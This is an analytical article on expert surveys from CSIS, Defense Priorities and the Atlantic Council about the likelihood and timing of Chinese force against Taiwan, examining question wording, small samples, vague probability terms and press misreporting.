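# Expert surveys on whether and when China will move against Taiwan

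## What the surveys ask, and the first CSIS poll in 2022

Taiwan is an island of about 23 million people with its own elected government. The People's Republic of China claims it as Chinese territory. The dispute goes back to the Chinese civil war. In 1949, the defeated Kuomintang retreated to the island while the Communist Party founded the People's Republic on the mainland. Beijing has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force, and Taiwan's government rejects China's claim to the island, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China responds to Taiwan election with new call for 'reunification'*.

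In an August 2022 white paper, the Chinese government promised to work for peaceful reunification and called force a last resort, but added that "we will not renounce the use of force", as quoted in Caixin's *Force Remains ‘Last Resort’ for Reunifying Taiwan, Beijing White Paper Says* (2022). Its position in late 2026 is much the same. After local elections in Taiwan, government spokesperson Zhu Fenglian repeated that "China must be and will be reunified", according to Xinhua's *Mainland says changes in Taiwan political landscape cannot derail China's reunification* (2026). Neither statement gives a date or a method.

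Since 2022 several think tanks have polled specialists on whether and when China will move against Taiwan. The best-known polls come from the China Power Project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, which ran its first in August and September 2022.

### What China could do

Much of the public argument is about invasion, but China has milder options, and a survey answer means little unless the reader knows which option the question covered. CSIS's *Surveying the Experts* gives the fullest definitions, in the questionnaire for its next survey, a year after the 2022 poll.

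A quarantine is an operation led by the Chinese coast guard or other law enforcement to control or reduce traffic to Taiwan. China might, for instance, order every cargo ship bound for the island to file a customs declaration with Chinese authorities before arriving, then board the ships that refuse. The aim is to show that China sets the terms of Taiwan's trade. The island stays partly open. CSIS argues that other countries would not see a quarantine as an act of war, and that Beijing could reverse it more easily than a blockade.

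In a blockade, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, would take the lead and cut off Taiwan's sea and air traffic, with or without heavy firepower. Lin, Hart and colleagues describe several versions in *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*. In the most violent, the PLA opens with missile strikes and pauses after a week to offer talks. A middle version relies on sea mines at the main ports, and the mildest uses neither mines nor strikes on the island. They consider the most violent version the most plausible, and they warn that a blockade could grow into an invasion if Taiwan held out or the United States intervened.

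An invasion is an amphibious landing meant to take control of Taiwan's main island. An accidental clash differs because it can happen without a decision in Beijing. For example, two aircraft or ships might collide, or a crew might misjudge a situation, leaving the governments with a crisis to manage.

### How an expert survey works

A public opinion poll can state a margin of error because it draws a random sample from a large population. Expert surveys don't sample randomly, since the organisers invite people whose judgement they value. For the 2024 survey, for example, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2024) required US participants to have substantial government experience or to be scholars who had testified before Congress. The results describe the people who answered, and how well those people represent experts in general depends on who was invited.

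The samples are also small. Each person accounts for about 1.6 percentage points in the full group of 64 respondents and 3.6 points in a subgroup of 28, so a gap of a few points can reflect the answers of just two or three people.

In most of these surveys, respondents rate likelihood in words rather than numbers. The 2022 CSIS scale offered "not at all likely", "unlikely", "possible", "likely" and "very likely", and the published percentages are the shares of respondents who chose each option. When 63 percent of experts called an invasion "possible", about 40 of 64 people chose that word. That result is compatible with almost any probability of invasion, since all 40 might have had a one-in-ten chance in mind. A probability forecast would require asking each respondent for a figure, and the 2022 results contain no such figures.

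Experts on Taiwan also have difficulty because many of the questions concern what Chinese leaders privately intend. In his essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, a veteran of the CIA's estimating office, separated facts that a rival is hiding from matters that nobody can know because the rival has not yet decided. A date for attacking Taiwan may be either a secret or a decision that China's leaders have not yet made.

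### The poll of August and September 2022

CSIS polled 64 people: 28 former high-level US officials from both Republican and Democratic administrations, 23 former government policy and intelligence analysts, and 13 experts from universities and think tanks. Sixty agreed to have their names published. The list includes Bonny Lin, the lead author of the write-up, so at least one organiser was also a respondent.

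The experts answered between 10 August and 8 September 2022, soon after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei on 2 and 3 August. China responded to the visit with live-fire drills in zones around the island and launched ballistic missiles, at least four of which flew over Taiwan by Japan's estimate. CSIS counted an average of nearly 26 Chinese aircraft a day entering Taiwan's air defence identification zone in the week of the visit, up from about three a day earlier in the year. The PLA declared the operation over on 10 August, the day the survey opened. CSIS had run no earlier poll for comparison, so how much the drills affected the answers cannot be known.

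Three questions asked how likely an event was within the next ten years.

| Answer | Amphibious invasion | Deliberate force short of invasion | Accident or collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | about 2% | 22% | 22% |
| Likely | 8% | 30% | 34% |
| Possible | 63% | 44% | 39% |
| Unlikely | 27% | 5% | 5% |
| Not at all likely | 2% at most | 0% | 0% |

The two small figures for invasion follow from the breakdown by group that CSIS published; the rest are its own.

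The main result is that only about six people thought an invasion likely or very likely, compared with 33 for lesser force and 36 for an accident. CSIS describes the 52 percent for lesser force as a slight majority, but one changed answer among the 64 would have made it an even split. The last two columns differ by only three people, so their order deserves no weight.

"Force short of invasion" is also a wide category. CSIS gave a blockade as its example, but seizing a small outlying island would also fit, so the 52 percent is not a figure for a blockade alone. CSIS did not ask separately about a quarantine.

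### What "possible" hides

The most common answer on invasion is the hardest to interpret, because people attach different odds to the same words. Sherman Kent ran into this problem in March 1951, when he and his colleagues on the CIA's Board of National Estimates wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department reader asked him what odds they had meant. Kent had meant 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the reader had assumed something far lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their odds ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

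Kent proposed keeping "possible" for events that are neither certain nor ruled out and whose odds nobody can judge. In a race with ten horses, he wrote, it is possible that any of them will win, even the one with three legs. An expert who ticks "possible" in this sense is declining to give odds. Kent conceded that in ordinary speech the word often means a fairly low chance, somewhere under 40 percent.

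*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, by David Wark, reports a 1960s survey in which 240 US intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers turned phrases about likelihood into percentages. They broadly agreed on "likely" (60 to 80 percent) and "unlikely" (10 to 30 percent), but not on "possibly". The most frequent answer for "possibly" was 50 percent, but barely half of the respondents came within ten points of it, and the answers ranged from about 10 to 80 percent. The study is old, but its respondents were government staff, as 51 of the 64 people in the CSIS poll once were.

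Wark's values allow a rough calculation of the panel's average estimate for an invasion within ten years. If "unlikely" means 20 percent, "likely" 70 and "very likely" 90, the average is about 18 percent when everyone who answered "possible" meant 10 percent, and about 62 percent when they all meant 80.

The layout of the questionnaire probably narrowed the range of what respondents meant by "possible". They saw it between "unlikely" and "likely", so on Wark's values it covers 30 to 60 percent. The average for invasion then falls between 31 and 50 percent, and the average for force short of invasion between about 55 and 68 percent. These averages give some support to CSIS's own reading that an invasion is "more unlikely than not" and lesser force is more likely than not. Respondents who avoided the middle option on invasion also lend some support, since they chose "unlikely" over the two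 higher answers by nearly three to one. This reading is still an interpretation, because no respondent gave a numerical probability.

Newspapers reported the results less carefully. Lee's *CSIS US Expert Survey*, a South Korean report from September 2022, gave a headline figure of 72 percent for a "possible invasion within 10 years" and said that many US experts "predict" that China will invade. The 72 percent appears to include everyone who answered "possible", "likely" or "very likely", about 46 people. Forty of them answered only "possible", which is not a prediction that China will invade.

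### Deadlines

CSIS also asked about timing, mostly through questions about Beijing's intentions. About 83 percent of respondents thought China had no plan to use significant military force against Taiwan by 2027. US officials say Xi Jinping wants the PLA to be able to take the island by that year. Respondents who saw no such plan could still worry that a provocation or a mistake would start a war in 2027.

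The panel divided on whether Beijing had set itself a "hard internal deadline". Some 44 percent said it had, and that the deadline was 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic and the date by which Chinese leaders want to complete what they call national rejuvenation. Another 42 percent said that Beijing would wait indefinitely as long as it still believed unification could happen. Only two people chose 2027. A few chose 2072 because they regarded 2049 as a soft target and thought fifty years was the longest China could allow itself. A deadline is the latest date for unification by any means, not a forecast of when China will attack, so someone who answered 2049 may well expect conflict sooner.

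On a related question about Beijing's general approach, 84 percent of respondents said it was willing to wait but would not accept the present situation for good, and only 6 percent thought it would accept it. Respondents who answered "indefinitely" therefore did not generally mean that Beijing was content. Four in five also believed that Beijing had no coherent strategy for getting what it wants.

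Eighty percent of respondents said the August drills were no sign that China was speeding up its timetable for large-scale force. For Xi's third term, which runs to 2027, 79 percent expected him to prioritize progress towards peaceful unification. That group was almost evenly divided on whether he was also willing to use large-scale force in pursuit of unification (41 percent of all respondents thought he was, and 38 percent thought he was not).

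### Triggers

Far more people expected an invasion if Taiwan declared independence. In that case, 77 percent thought China would invade immediately, which CSIS defined as within six months. This question was conditional, so the answers don't show how likely the experts thought a declaration was. But only six people rated an invasion likely over ten years, which suggests that most of the panel did not expect Taiwan to declare independence. CSIS similarly concluded that most of these experts thought Beijing was not looking for a chance to invade but might feel forced to if Taiwan or the United States crossed a red line.

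The response that experts expected from China depended on which red line was crossed. The United States has long declined to say whether it would defend Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. If Washington dropped it and made a firm promise, 64 percent expected China to provoke a crisis and 31 percent expected a milder response, mainly diplomatic protests. Nobody expected an immediate invasion. All 64 respondents believed Beijing already assumes that US troops would defend Taiwan against an unprovoked invasion, so it would learn little from a promise. This helps to explain why only two thought the promise would deter China from using force.

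### Former senior officials and the rest

CSIS compared the 28 former senior officials with the other 36 respondents, the former analysts and the scholars together.

| Answer | Former senior officials | Other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion within ten years is possible | 79% | 50% |
| Invasion is likely or very likely | 0% | 17% |
| Force short of invasion is very likely | 11% | 31% |
| Beijing has a hard deadline of 2049 | 39% | 47% |
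| Beijing will wait indefinitely | 50% | 36% |
| The August 2022 drills showed a faster timetable | 29% | 14% |
| China would invade at once if Taiwan declared independence | 79% | 75% |

The 50 percent in the first row was calculated by subtraction from the CSIS totals. Former officials were more likely than the others to choose the vague middle answer on invasion, while the others' answers spread out in both directions. None of the six people who rated an invasion as likely was a former official. If those six answers had been distributed at random among the 64 people, that would have happened only about once in forty tries, so the difference is probably real.

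Differences in vocabulary don't explain why the former officials were slower to use a strong word. Wark found that policy officers attached somewhat lower odds than analysts to several of the same phrases ("highly likely" meant 80 percent to them and 90 to the analysts), and people for whom a strong word means lower odds should be quicker to use it.

They were more worried than the other group on one question, which was about the meaning of the August drills. About eight of the 28 took the drills as a sign of a faster timetable, compared with five of the 36. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

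## The 2024 survey of US and Taiwanese experts

The 2022 poll covered only American experts. For its next survey, CSIS put the same twenty questions to 52 experts from the United States and 35 from Taiwan. They answered between 28 November and 15 December 2023, before Taiwan's presidential election of 13 January 2024. William Lai of the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing accuses of seeking independence, won the election. CSIS published the results of the survey on 22 January.

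### Who answered

The Americans qualified by having served in government or testified to Congress. The Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR), a Taiwanese think tank, helped Lin, Hart and colleagues (2024) identify and invite leading scholars for the Taiwanese group. The two groups may therefore differ in profession as well as nationality. They include supporters of the major US and Taiwanese parties, but CSIS gives no breakdown.

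At least six of the named respondents had worked on the survey or on the research behind it. Bonny Lin and INDSR's Shen Ming-shih co-wrote the report, and Allen Yu helped translate the questions. Thirteen of the 35 Taiwanese respondents withheld their names, compared with five of the 52 Americans, so outsiders can check less about the Taiwanese group. CSIS paid for the report from its general funds. Taiwan's representative office in Washington supported the launch event, according to CSIS's *Surveying U.S. and Taiwan Experts* (2024).

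### Where the groups differ

On most of the main questions, the Taiwanese experts rated China as less capable or less willing to escalate than the Americans did. They were also less sure that the United States would help.

| Share who thought that | US | Taiwan | Gap (points) | Margin if samples were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China can already carry out a quarantine | 90% | 62% | 28 | 18 |
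| China can already carry out a blockade | 80% | 60% | 20 | 19 |
| China can already carry out an invasion | 27% | 17% | 10 | 17 |
| A Taiwan Strait crisis is likely in 2024 | 67% | 57% | 10 | 21 |
| China would be willing to use a nuclear weapon | 44% | 11% | 33 | 17 |
| China would fight intensely for over a year | 71% | 51% | 20 | 21 |
| The US would intervene against an invasion | 96% | 72% | 24 | 16 |
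| The US would intervene against a quarantine | 63% | 40% | 23 | 21 |

The last column, which is not from CSIS, is a rough test of whether a gap could be due to luck. Suppose both groups were random samples from large populations of experts. The 95 percent margin on the gap between two shares p₁ and p₂, in samples of n₁ and n₂ people, is then

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

Asked about the chance of a crisis, 35 of 52 Americans and 20 of 35 Taiwanese answered "likely" or "very likely". That is a gap of 10 points, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.0042 + 0.0070), or about 21 points. The real difference could therefore be anywhere from 31 points higher among Americans to 11 points higher among Taiwanese. CSIS also says that this difference was not significant. On nuclear weapons, 23 Americans and four Taiwanese answered yes. That gap of 33 points has a margin of 17, so it is unlikely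 to be due to chance.

The experts were not randomly sampled, which weakens the test. The formula accounts only for chance variation in who is sampled, and it can't correct for INDSR inviting people who share an outlook, or for busy or dissenting experts declining. Langer (2026), a pollster, quotes guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that a margin of sampling error is "misleading" for self-selected samples. The formula can also overstate the error. If INDSR had reached nearly every specialist in Taiwan, little sampling error would remain, and even a 10-point gap could be real. The questionnaire also allows about forty comparisons between the groups, and about two of those would exceed their margins by chance even if the groups held identical views.

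The wording of several questions also matters. CSIS asked whether China "would be willing to use (detonate) a nuclear weapon" against US or coalition forces in a conflict over Taiwan, and allowed only yes or no. An expert who thought nuclear use was unlikely but possible could reasonably have answered either way. In their write-up, Lin and colleagues describe a long war in which China feels threatened, but the questionnaire mentions neither condition.

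The question about a long war was also about willingness, specifically how long Beijing would be willing to keep up large-scale fighting. In *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, Lin and colleagues later cited the survey as showing that many experts believe China "could sustain" major operations, but CSIS had not asked about China's capacity to do so.

Nearly half of each group was "completely confident" that the United States would fight an invasion (49 percent of the Taiwanese and 46 percent of the Americans). The groups differed because more Taiwanese experts had doubts. Ten were only slightly confident or not confident at all, compared with two Americans. These answers date from Joe Biden's presidency. In December 2025, most US experts told CSIS that Beijing saw Washington as less committed to Taiwan than a year earlier.

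The groups agreed on much else. The most common estimate in both was that Taiwan could hold out against a blockade for one to three months without significant US military help. Sixty percent of the Americans and 69 percent of the Taiwanese thought a blockade alone could not force unification, and about a third of each group thought it might if China could also credibly threaten an invasion. Fewer than a third of each group thought a long economic slump would make China more likely to use force.

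### The conditional questions

About 80 percent of both groups rated a "highly kinetic" blockade, one that includes strikes on the island, as likely or very likely in the next five years "if Beijing's primary goal is to immediately force Taiwan's ...". This is one of the survey's best-known results, and it is easy to misread as a forecast that doesn't depend on that condition.

The 80 percent is a share of people: 70 of the 87 respondents chose one of the two higher answers. They chose it after accepting, for the sake of the question, that Beijing had already decided to force unification. CSIS never asked how likely that decision was. Without it, nobody can work out the chance of a blockade, because

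chance of a blockade = (chance of the decision × chance of a blockade given the decision) + (chance of no decision × chance of a blockade anyway).

Two experts could both have ticked "very likely" because they think a violent blockade is 80 percent likely once Beijing has decided. But if one puts the chance of that decision at 5 percent and the other at 50 percent, their overall estimates are 4 percent and 40 percent, leaving aside blockades for other reasons.

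CSIS also asked about the same six actions under a milder assumption, that Beijing wants to punish Taiwan and change its policies without forcing immediate unification. The table gives the combined shares of respondents who answered "likely" or "very likely", calculated from CSIS's charts.

| Action within five years | To punish: US | To punish: Taiwan | To unify: US | To unify: Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
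| Quarantine of outlying islands | 65% | 66% | 50% | 57% |
| Quarantine of the main island | 46% | 71% | 63% | 89% |
| Seizure of an outlying island | 42% | 31% | 71% | 66% |
| Blockade from a distance | 23% | 51% | 73% | 77% |
| Highly kinetic blockade | 10% | 34% | 81% | 80% |
| Invasion | 6% | 14% | 67% | 77% |

Answers depended heavily on Beijing's assumed goal. Five Americans expected a violent blockade if Beijing only wanted to punish Taiwan, and 42 expected one if it wanted unification. Respondents rated each action separately, so the shares in each column add up to far more than 100 percent. Those who thought a violent blockade likely also tended to think an invasion likely, so many may have pictured one leading to the other.

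Lin and colleagues conclude that a quarantine was the least likely action if Beijing wanted immediate unification. That fits the American answers, but 31 of the 35 Taiwanese experts rated a quarantine of the main island as likely in that case, three more than said the same of a violent blockade. Their answers to another question help explain this. Asked why Beijing would impose a quarantine, 58 percent of the Americans said it would be to apply pressure without fighting, but only 26 percent of the Taiwanese agreed. Nearly half of the Taiwanese chose "all of the above", which included preparing for a blockade or an invasion.

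The Taiwanese experts were generally calm, with the main exception in the two "punish" columns, where they rated most actions as more likely than the Americans did. The difference was largest for blockades. About half of the Taiwanese experts expected a blockade from a distance, compared with a quarter of the Americans. Seizing an outlying island was the only action that more Americans expected.

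The question about 2027 was also conditional. CSIS told the experts to assume that Beijing believed Taiwan had crossed a major red line towards independence. It then asked whether Xi Jinping's order for the PLA to be capable of taking Taiwan by 2027 made a quarantine or blockade more likely than an invasion. Only 13 percent of the Americans and 6 percent of the Taiwanese said the order affected their view. These answers are about which method China would choose after a provocation, so they don't show that 94 percent of Taiwanese experts thought the date irrelevant to whether or when China might attack.

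### How the press reported it

Some reports dropped the conditions. The Hill's *Crisis in the Taiwan Strait likely in 2024, experts say* called a blockade or quarantine "the most likely scenario" in the same sentence as the forecast of a crisis that year, so a reader could easily conclude that most experts expected a blockade in 2024. The headline of Radio Free Asia's *China unlikely to invade Taiwan in next 5 years* gives a forecast that CSIS never asked for, although the article itself keeps the "if" before the 80 percent figure.

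*China is unable to invade Taiwan, most U.S. and Taiwanese experts say* (Radio Free Asia and Axios, 2024) also changed the time frame of the capability answers. CSIS had asked what China could do at the time of the survey, but both outlets reported the answers as what it could do "within the next five years". An expert might well think China was unable to invade in 2023 but would be able to by 2028.

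Other errors concerned the type of action. The Taipei Times kept the condition about punishing Taiwan but reported that China would most likely resort to "blockading" the island, whereas the experts had considered a quarantine more likely. Taiwan News wrote that nearly half of the Taiwanese experts expected "coercive military action" after an unwelcome election result, but they had chosen coercive nonmilitary action.

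CSIS is partly to blame, because a heading in its summary reads "Quarantine or Blockade More Likely than Invasion in the Next Five Years" without stating any condition. The ranking has some support, since more experts rated a violent blockade likely than rated an invasion likely under both assumptions. Among the Taiwanese experts, though, the difference was only one person under the assumption of forced unification.

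### Why the groups might differ

CSIS summarises the national differences by saying that the Taiwanese experts saw less of a threat from China. That fits their answers on capability and nuclear weapons, but not those on punishment, where they were more inclined than the Americans to expect blockades. Their views are consistent if they saw China as weaker than the Americans did, but more willing to use the strength it had.

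CSIS suggests that respondents gave China's ability to invade low ratings because they took possible US intervention into account. This may explain why both groups rated an invasion as harder than a blockade. It can't explain why the Americans were less doubtful about an invasion than the Taiwanese, because the Americans were more confident that the US would intervene, which should have made them more doubtful. However, the 10-point gap could be due to chance.

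77 percent of the Taiwanese experts and 67 percent of the Americans thought an invasion likely if Beijing wanted immediate unification. CSIS suspects the gap arose because some Americans expected China to wait until after 2027, and it found three such experts among those who rated an invasion unlikely. Counting all three as "likely" would cut the gap from 10 points to about four, so this could explain much of the difference, but the original gap was small enough to be noise.

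CSIS gives two reasons for lower Taiwanese confidence in the United States. Taiwanese experts may be more aware that US support depends on Taiwan not provoking a conflict, and Chinese disinformation in Taiwan encourages doubt about American help. Both are plausible, but the survey can't confirm either because CSIS didn't vary who had started the crisis or ask what respondents had read. If disinformation had weakened confidence generally, it should also have reduced the share of Taiwanese experts who were completely sure of US help against an invasion, but that share was as high as among the Americans.

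A general Taiwanese tendency to play down the threat is an unlikely explanation. Brookings (2025) describes parallel public polls in which 64 percent of Taiwanese and about 48 percent of Americans saw China's territorial ambitions as a critical threat. Those polls measured how serious people think the threat is, whereas CSIS mostly asked experts about China's abilities and plans. Someone can consider the threat critical and still doubt that the PLA could land on Taiwan.

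Translation may account for part of the exception on blockades. The Taiwanese received the questionnaire in Chinese and English, and the Chinese version used *keneng* for "likely", which can also mean just "possible". Some may therefore have chosen it at lower odds than an American would need to choose "likely". But the question about a crisis in 2024 used the same labels, and the Taiwanese share was lower on that question, so translation can't fully explain the exception.

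### Checking the forecasts for 2024

Three of the questions were about 2024. For the crisis question, CSIS described a situation like that of 1995–96, with a significant rise in tension, at least one major PLA exercise to coerce Taiwan, and renewed Chinese threats of force. The Hill reported that Ivan Kanapathy, a respondent who spoke at the launch, called the majority's expectation of a crisis "surprising" because Washington and Beijing both wanted to avoid provoking each other.

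China held two major exercises that year. The first, Joint Sword-2024A, began on 23 May, three days after Lai's inauguration, and lasted two days. Chinese officials called it a "strong punishment" for separatist acts, according to CSIS's *How Is China Responding to the Inauguration of Taiwan’s President William Lai?*. Taiwan counted up to 62 aircraft and 27 navy ships in a day. Joint Sword-2024B followed on 14 October, four days after Lai's National Day speech, and lasted about 13 hours. Taiwan counted 153 aircraft that day, and CSIS reports that 111 crossed the midline of the strait or entered Taiwan's air defence zone, about double the previous record. A Chinese defence ministry spokesperson said the PLA would advance further with each act of "Taiwan independence" until the issue was "completely resolved".

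The exercises clearly meet one part of the definition, and the spokesperson's words can reasonably count as a threat of force. It is less clear whether tension rose sharply. China made 3,075 military flights into Taiwan's air defence zone in 2024, 81 percent more than in 2023, according to CSIS's *China Escalates Cross-Strait Military Activity Under Taiwan President William Lai*. Ma and Tang (2024), in *Joint Sword-2024B*, argue that each exercise since 2022 had come closer to the island and grown more intense, but the Global Taiwan Institute (2024) called the October drill "relatively modest in scale". The drill was short, but the number of aircraft makes it hard to call small.

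The comparison with 1995–96 is the weakest part of the case. In that crisis, China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. China reportedly launched two missiles on the day of the October drill, but fired them inland. CSIS calls the events of August 2022 the Fourth Taiwan Strait Crisis, but its account of the May 2024 drill refers to a "future crisis".

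The forecast therefore came true if the listed conditions are enough, and probably failed if the year had to resemble 1995–96. The looser reading is easy to satisfy, since China had also held major exercises in 2022 and 2023. The word "crisis" has also become harder to apply. Rapp-Hooper (2026) testified to the US House of Representatives that Chinese pressure used to come in isolated bursts, after which activity returned to normal, but that a heavy presence now continues when exercises end.

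The other two questions about 2024 are easier to score. CSIS asked for the most escalatory step Beijing was likely to take that year if it disliked the election result, as it clearly did. Sixty percent of the American experts chose a large exercise encircling Taiwan, which is what happened. Only 43 percent of the Taiwanese experts chose this, while 49 percent of them expected Beijing to go no further than nonmilitary pressure. After the May drill, CSIS pointed out that this last expectation had been wrong. The Americans did better, but a 17-point gap between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

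A third of the Taiwanese experts wrongly expected the strongest response between the election and the inauguration. About two in five experts in each group thought Beijing would wait to see whether Lai changed policy, which was partly right. China waited for Lai's speech before holding its exercise, but it acted within three days, before he had much time to change any policy.

Most of the survey's other forecasts cover the five years to the end of 2028. Many are conditional on Beijing adopting a particular aim, and can't be scored unless it does.

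## Later surveys and why their answers differ

CSIS polled US experts again from 1 to 18 December 2025, asking 79 people 17 questions. Most of the questions were about US–China relations in general, and none repeated the earlier ones about how likely an invasion or a blockade was. Other organisations have asked about likelihood, and their results seem to conflict. In early 2025, about 85 percent of one group of US specialists called an invasion within five years unlikely. Late that year, 70 percent of a larger international group agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years.

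### The CSIS poll of December 2025

CSIS asked whether the risk of a US–China military conflict over Taiwan in the next three years was higher or lower than a year earlier. Of the 79 experts, 41 percent said higher, 24 percent said lower, and 35 percent saw no change. CSIS concludes that the experts "see the risk of a war over Taiwan rising", but only about 32 of them said it was higher, while about 19 said it was lower. If those 51 or so experts had each chosen between higher and lower by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would have come up about one time in ten.

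The question covered only the direction of change, so an expert whose estimate had risen from 1 to 2 percent would answer "higher", as would one whose estimate had risen from 20 to 40 percent. It also concerned a war between China and the United States, so a Chinese attack on Taiwan would count only if the United States fought. An expert who thought President Trump was less likely to defend Taiwan might see a greater risk of a Chinese attack but a smaller risk of a US–China war.

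CSIS also asked where Chinese military escalation, deliberate or accidental, was most likely in 2026. The South China Sea was chosen by 43 percent and the Taiwan Strait by 33 percent, a difference of about eight people. CSIS suggests that China may see the Philippines as a weaker opponent than Taiwan, and that a clash in the South China Sea is less likely to grow into a major war. An expert could therefore pick the South China Sea and still consider Taiwan the more dangerous dispute.

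Another question was about Xi Jinping's purges of the PLA. Of the 42 military members of the Communist Party's Central Committee, only 15 attended its October 2025 meeting. Even so, 13 percent of the experts thought the purges had damaged readiness enough to prevent China from using significant force in the next two years. About 57 percent said the purges had a major impact but left China able to use such force, which is not a prediction that it will.

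### Invasion in five years, or force in ten

Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, ran its survey over about two months from late January 2025. It invited 162 US-based specialists who had testified to a congressional commission on China, published on Asian security in leading journals, or worked in Asia programmes at think tanks and universities. Fifty-one replied, according to Kavanagh (2025), in *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?*

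The survey's respondents could rate "a Chinese military invasion of Taiwan in the next five years" as very likely, somewhat likely, somewhat unlikely or very unlikely. About 85 percent chose one of the two "unlikely" answers, nobody chose "very likely", and the remaining seven or eight people chose "somewhat likely".

The 111 experts who did not answer, more than two-thirds of those invited, may hold different views from those who did. If they had split evenly, the share answering "unlikely" would fall to about 61 percent, still a majority. Readers cannot repeat this calculation for the December 2025 CSIS poll, because CSIS says only that it approached "dozens" of people.

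The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, polls strategists and professional forecasters from its own network every autumn about the decade ahead. The appendix to its *Global Foresight 2023* (2023) gives the statement put to respondents: "Within the next ten years, China will attempt to retake Taiwan by force." (A chart in the main text prints the Taiwan results under a question about Russia and NATO.) They could agree or disagree, strongly or somewhat, or answer "don't know".

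| Edition | Polled | Respondents | US citizens | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | autumn 2022 | 167 | 60% | 70% | 12% |
| 2024 | November 2023 | 288 | 60% | 50% | 15% |
| 2025 | November–December 2024 | 357 | 55% | 65% | 15% |
| 2026 | November–December 2025 | 447 | 52% | 70% | 21% |

In the 2023 edition, 149 of the 167 respondents answered the Taiwan question. That edition said the result supported warnings from US officials about a Chinese campaign by 2027. The result can't support those warnings, because someone who expected an attack in 2032 would also have agreed with the statement.

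### How both results can be true

Part of the gap comes from the length of the period. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of an attack is the same every year. If the chance over five years is p, the chance over ten is

1 − (1 − p)².

If the risk stays constant, a five-year chance of 20 percent becomes 36 percent over ten years, and 30 percent becomes 51 percent. An expert who puts the five-year chance at 30 percent could therefore consistently answer "unlikely" for five years and "somewhat agree" for ten. But this holds only for five-year chances between about 29 and 50 percent. To give both answers consistently, an expert with a lower figure would have to think the danger grows after the first five years, for example because the PLA will be stronger by then.

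How a survey defines the event matters at least as much. An attempt to retake Taiwan by force could be an invasion or a blockade meant to make the island surrender. CSIS's 2022 poll gives an idea of how much the definition matters, because it asked the same 64 people about invasion and lesser force over the same ten years. Ten percent thought an invasion likely or very likely, and 52 percent thought the same of lesser force.

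Some of the Atlantic Council's respondents were probably thinking of something smaller than a full-scale war. In the 2023 edition, 64 percent of those who expected China to use force also expected the US and Chinese economies to be less interdependent by 2033, barely more than the 58 percent among all respondents. Another 22 percent of those who expected force thought the economies would become more interdependent. These answers are hard to reconcile with expecting a war between the two countries. Respondents may also have answered each question without considering what their answer implied for the others.

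The answer scales differ too. In the 2023 edition, 70 percent of respondents agreed, including 58 percent who agreed only "somewhat". Those respondents may have thought an attack slightly more likely than not, or just found the idea plausible. Defense Priorities offered no middle option, so unsure experts had to pick a side.

The 2022 CSIS poll offered a middle option, "possible", which 40 of the 64 respondents chose for an invasion. Of the other 24, 18 chose one of the two lower answers. If the 40 had had to choose a side and had split the same way, about 75 percent of the panel would have called an invasion within ten years unlikely. That is close to the 85 percent that Defense Priorities found for five years, and a shorter period should produce a higher figure. The two groups of specialists therefore seem to have held similar views of an invasion.

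It's harder to say how much the choice of respondents contributed. The Atlantic Council's respondents are mostly generalists, who answered questions on topics from NATO to cryptocurrencies. Their views on Taiwan were connected to their general outlook. In the 2025 edition, 79 percent of those who expected another world war also expected China to attack Taiwan, compared with an implied figure of about 56 percent among everyone else. Some connection is reasonable, since a war over Taiwan could become a world war. No organisation has put an identical question to generalists and specialists, so the effect of expertise can't be separated from the effect of wording.

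Government experience doesn't explain the gap either. In the 2023 edition, 88 percent of the government employees, who numbered only about 25 judging by the percentages, agreed that China would use force. None of the 28 former senior officials in the 2022 CSIS poll thought an invasion likely. The two groups responded within months of each other, but they answered very different questions.

This pattern is older than the 2025 polls. Von Sydow (2024), in *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, reviewed forecasts from 2013 to 2023. Many experts thought China would probably use some kind of force within ten years, but forecasters rated the overall risk of war as low.

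### Whether opinion has changed

Among these polls, only the Atlantic Council's has repeated a likelihood question often enough to show a trend. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2024) write in *Welcome to 2034* that they had asked "this same question" the year before, so new wording doesn't explain the fall from 70 to 50 percent. *Global Foresight 2036*, the 2026 edition, warns in its introduction that some questions "differ slightly from year to year", but it compares the Taiwan figure directly with those of the previous two years and mentions no change to the question.

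Both surveys offered a "don't know" option, so a new middle option doesn't explain the fall in agreement either. About 8 percent chose "don't know" in autumn 2022, and the published shares for November 2023 (50 percent agreeing and 30 percent disagreeing) leave about 20 percent. More than half of the fall in agreement was therefore matched by a rise in "don't know" answers, and the rest by a rise in disagreement. Aylward and colleagues suggest that Russia's difficulties in Ukraine or China's economic troubles had led experts to reassess Beijing's intentions or abilities.

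Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to 2036*, present the later rise from 50 to 65 and then 70 percent as a sign that an attack is becoming more likely. They leave out the first poll, in which 70 percent also agreed. Across the whole series, total agreement fell and then returned to its starting level, while strong agreement rose from 12 to 21 percent.

The margin formula used above for the 2024 survey shows roughly which changes are larger than chance would produce. The 20-point fall has a margin of about 9 points, and the 15-point rise has a margin of about 8. The last rise, of 5 points, has a margin of 6 to 7 and could easily be due to chance. Changes in the sample may also have contributed, since it more than doubled in size while its share of US citizens fell.

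The ten-year period also moves forward with each poll, so someone who has always expected an attack in 2035 would have disagreed with the statement in 2022 and agreed with it in 2025.

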